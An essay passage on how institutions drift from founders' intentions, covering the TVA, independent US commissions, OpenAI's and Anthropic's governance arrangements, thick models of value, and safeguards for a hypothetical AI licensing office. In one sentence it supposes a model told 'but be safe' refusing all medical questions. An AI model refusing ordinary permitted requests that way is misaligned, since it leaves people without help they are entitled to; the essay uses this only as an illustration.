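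An institution sometimes gives up one purpose to protect another. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government had created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. The authority promised to work through local institutions. In farming, this meant the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Their support helped protect the electricity programme from its opponents. In return, they gained so much influence over farm policy that the authority favoured larger farmers and opposed other federal agencies trying to help poorer ones. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to avert a threat and they change what it does. McCubbins and colleagues describe the same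 technique of giving chosen groups a permanent role, but here it helped defeat part of the original plan.

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that designers know too little. When people cross rough ground, each walker makes the way slightly easier for the next, and a path forms that nobody planned. Hayek believed that languages, markets and much of the common law grew in a similar way, and that they use more knowledge than any designer could collect. He wanted lawmakers to set general rules without aiming at particular results. But unplanned orders can also be bad, as when bribery becomes widespread. Hayek also saw a place for deliberate design, and in 1979 he proposed a legislature with 15-year terms, to which each generation would elect some of its own members at the age of 45.

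### How institutions change without anyone abolishing them

Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, describe what can happen to a design once other people run it. Rules are always somewhat ambiguous, and the people who enforce them are often not the ones who wrote them. The likely kind of change depends on how much discretion the rules leave and whether defenders of the old arrangement can block reform:

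| | Little discretion | A lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block reform | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders can't block reform | Displacement | Conversion |

- In displacement, new rules replace old ones. Market institutions in China, for example, gradually took over from state-controlled ones.
- In layering, people add new rules beside the old. European conservatives who couldn't dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, hoping that these would matter more in the long run.
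- In drift, circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party neglected to give growing cities more seats in parliament, which helped it to stay in power.
- In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose. The YMCA turned from a mainly religious mission into a broader community organisation.

"Institutional drift" is often used broadly to mean any change in what an institution does while its formal rules stay the same, which includes both drift and conversion. This could easily happen to the licensing office. If its maximum fine is $1 million and the company's revenue grows from $50 million to $5 billion, the fine shrinks from 2% of revenue to 0.02%, although nobody has decided to weaken it. Founders who foresee this can set the fine as a percentage of revenue, but they won't foresee everything. In a mathematical model by Callander and Krehbiel,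 political institutions could in principle cancel out drift completely, but self-interested legislators rarely let this happen.

Still, people inside an institution can often resist gradual change. Capoccia argues that they can delay or redirect it if, for example, the institution lets them decide when to discuss reform. An arrangement can also succeed for reasons its designers didn't expect. Mahoney and Thelen describe how President Franklin Roosevelt financed US pensions through workers' own contributions, partly so that populists couldn't expand them recklessly. Decades later, the same arrangement helped protect the pensions from conservatives who wanted to cut them.

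### The independent commissions

The US Federal Trade Commission shows how a legal safeguard can last for a century and then fail suddenly. Congress created the commission in 1914 so that experts could enforce the law on fair competition without taking orders from the party in power. It gave the five commissioners staggered seven-year terms, allowed at most three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on removal in 1935, and Congress went on to create many similar bodies.

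In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he could, and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who answers to the voters, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. It also doubted that such agencies had ever been truly independent, since freedom from the president often left them more subservient to Congress.

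The commission survived, with powers under about 80 statutes, but it lost more than one safeguard. The limit of three members from one party still applies, but a president can now defeat its purpose by dismissing every member from the other party. The dissenting justices pointed out that only two commissioners were left.

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, described a further problem. Congress could give these agencies powers by a simple majority, and seems to have done so partly because it expected the agencies to be independent. Any president who likes having those powers will veto a bill to take them back, so Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override the veto. The agencies therefore still have those powers, without the independence that made the powers acceptable.

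McCubbins and colleagues noted in 1989 that politicians are less able to bind the Supreme Court in advance than to bind an agency, because only new legislation can check the Court. On a constitutional question, ordinary legislation can't check it either.

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it refused by 5–4 to let the president remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, while her lawsuit continued. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause". The Court held that this limit was constitutional because the country's first national banks had also been free of presidential control. It also held that the president had to give Cook notice and a chance to respond before removing her. The Federal Reserve kept its protection mainly because of its history, which the founders of other institutions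 can't copy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the ruling will reach other commissions that issue binding rules, judge cases and sue in federal court. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda of Yale argues that a new AI regulator would get no exception because AI has no comparable tradition. Freedman, who wants private verifiers to measure AI risks, replies that legal protection was always partly an illusion because commissioners had other reasons to please a president. That may be true, but the president dismissed two commissioners, evidently because he thought it would make a difference.

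### Promises by AI companies

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it could develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors. It soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019, it created a company that could pay investors but capped their returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission, not to the investors.

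In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but not enough people were willing to respect it.

Investors also wanted a more ordinary company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the caps on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

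The nonprofit's formal control survived, probably because officials outside the company could insist on it. That control may mean less in practice, since at first nearly the same people sat on both boards.

Anthropic tried to give outsiders a firmer position. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. That is a reasonable precaution, but the same power would let shareholders get rid of the trust if it became inconvenient. The trust has not yet been through a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI, so its strength under pressure is unknown.

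In 2023, Anthropic made another commitment, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. This was a company policy that its board could change after consulting the trust. In February 2026, with competitors advancing quickly and no law requiring them to pause as well, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It continued to publish assessments of its models' risks, in the reports that METR has been reviewing.

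Anthropic's argument about the effects of pausing alone may be right, but people could have made it in 2023, and a commitment is meant to hold even when breaking it looks sensible. Anthropic's board was bound by the promise but could also release the company from it. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic can tell the public about such a change but can't prevent it. A promise to pause if the main competitors did the same would have been easier to keep, although it would have achieved nothing if they refused.

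### Carrying a value through an institution

Founders also need later managers to understand what they valued, and board seats don't ensure this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies how values get lost between the levels of an institution or a society. The title refers to aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time, with what people value. An AI system that faithfully serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals are bad for people.

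Suppose someone joins a social network because she wants closer friendships. The software that chooses what she sees measures her engagement, the company counts daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Suppose also that engagement has a correlation of 0.7 with the closeness of her friendships, and that each later measure has the same correlation with the one before it but carries no other information about her friendships. In a simple linear model, revenue then has a correlation of only 0.34 with what she wanted. The company could earn more every year while she saw less of her friends.

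Edelman and colleagues reject two common ways of passing values on. One, often used by economists and AI developers, is to record preferences, which rank options from best to worst. A ranking doesn't show whether someone keeps scrolling at two in the morning from interest or from compulsion. Researchers can exclude choices driven by addiction, but they need something other than the ranking to decide what counts as addiction. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. Two groups that disagree about free speech could argue and perhaps change their minds, but their rankings make the dispute look like a difference in taste.

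Plain text, such as a company's mission statement or a list of principles for an AI model, can include reasons but is often too vague. If a developer tells a model to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which is right. Text can also include slogans, which may express loyalty to a group more than a person's values. And if the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model might start to refuse all medical questions.

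Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set requirements for what counts as a value and record how values support one another. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. One possible requirement is that a value must be more than a means to something else, so getting rich would usually not count. Another is that a new value must improve on an old one, which it could do by covering something the old one left out. For example, if honesty and tact conflict, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

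The best-developed example is an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which an AI model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asked people what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, not just whether they were for or against abortion. Some people who first wanted to quote the Bible turned out to care whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a particular situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

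This is encouraging, but it tests only the first step, in which people say what they value. It doesn't show that a company would still act on those values when it had quarterly targets to meet. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

A better record of values also doesn't remove the incentive to ignore them. A company that runs a social network might understand friendship and still earn more when its users keep scrolling. Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay companies according to how much those users' lives improve. That would change the incentive, but companies would then try to influence how improvement is measured. Someone also has to decide which statements express values and which are slogans, and a person who says "family values" may feel that she has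 already described what she cares about.

### Firmness and correction

A device that stops successors from abandoning a good rule also stops them from correcting a bad one. Suppose successors will propose 100 changes to the licensing office's rules, 60 harmful and 40 beneficial. A simple majority would pass them all. A two-thirds requirement would block 48 of the harmful changes, but also 20 of the beneficial ones, since those have opponents too. This is a net benefit if all the changes matter equally.

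But suppose the founders made more mistakes, so that 20 of the changes would be harmful and 80 would be improvements. The same requirement would then block 16 harmful changes and 40 improvements. The founders can't easily tell which case they are in, because they would already have corrected any mistakes they could see.

Founders can choose between devices that fail in different ways:

| Device | If successors do nothing | Who can end or change the rule | Main danger |
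|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule expires | Anyone who can block its renewal | A good rule disappears |
| Supermajority | The rule continues | A large majority | A bad rule stays |
| Outside trustees | The trustees keep applying it | The trustees, or whoever can replace them | The trustees grow passive or too close to the managers |

A sunset clause makes people reconsider a rule, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct. But it also gives opponents a regular opportunity to end the rule. The US Congress chartered the country's first two national banks for 20 years each. It let the first charter expire in 1811 and chartered the Second Bank five years later, after severe financial instability. In 1832, Congress voted to renew the second charter early, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson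 would have needed Congress to repeal it. The United States then had no central bank until 1913 and went through five major financial panics before it did.

A supermajority requirement protects a rule from this kind of opponent, but it can also protect an arrangement that nobody chose. For example, Congress would now need a two-thirds vote to take powers back from the president, even though no Congress ever voted to give the president full control of the independent commissions.

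Unlike an expiry date or a vote count, trustees can ask whether a particular change serves the original purpose. They need good information, and will probably get much of it from the managers they are supposed to restrain. They also need someone to back them. OpenAI's board had no such backer in 2023, but two years later the attorneys general gave the nonprofit's claims some force.

The founders of the licensing office could use all three devices for different rules. The duty to publish serious failures is likely to remain a good idea however AI develops, so they could require a two-thirds vote of the legislature to abolish it. The inspection checklist could expire every three years, because the company's technology will change and the company will learn what the checklist covers. If the office is still using the old list when it expires, someone will have to explain why. Trustees from hospitals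 and patients' organisations could choose the director, and a court could enforce their decision, although a US federal office with power over companies would now probably need a director whom the president can dismiss.

Recording the reason for each rule would also help. Suppose the founders require officials to visit without notice to check original records, and write down that this is because the company used to choose which 200 records they saw. If an official later proposes telephoning the company the day before, her colleagues can see that this would defeat the purpose. And if hospitals start sending every record straight to a public archive, the officials can drop the visits without going against the founders' intentions.
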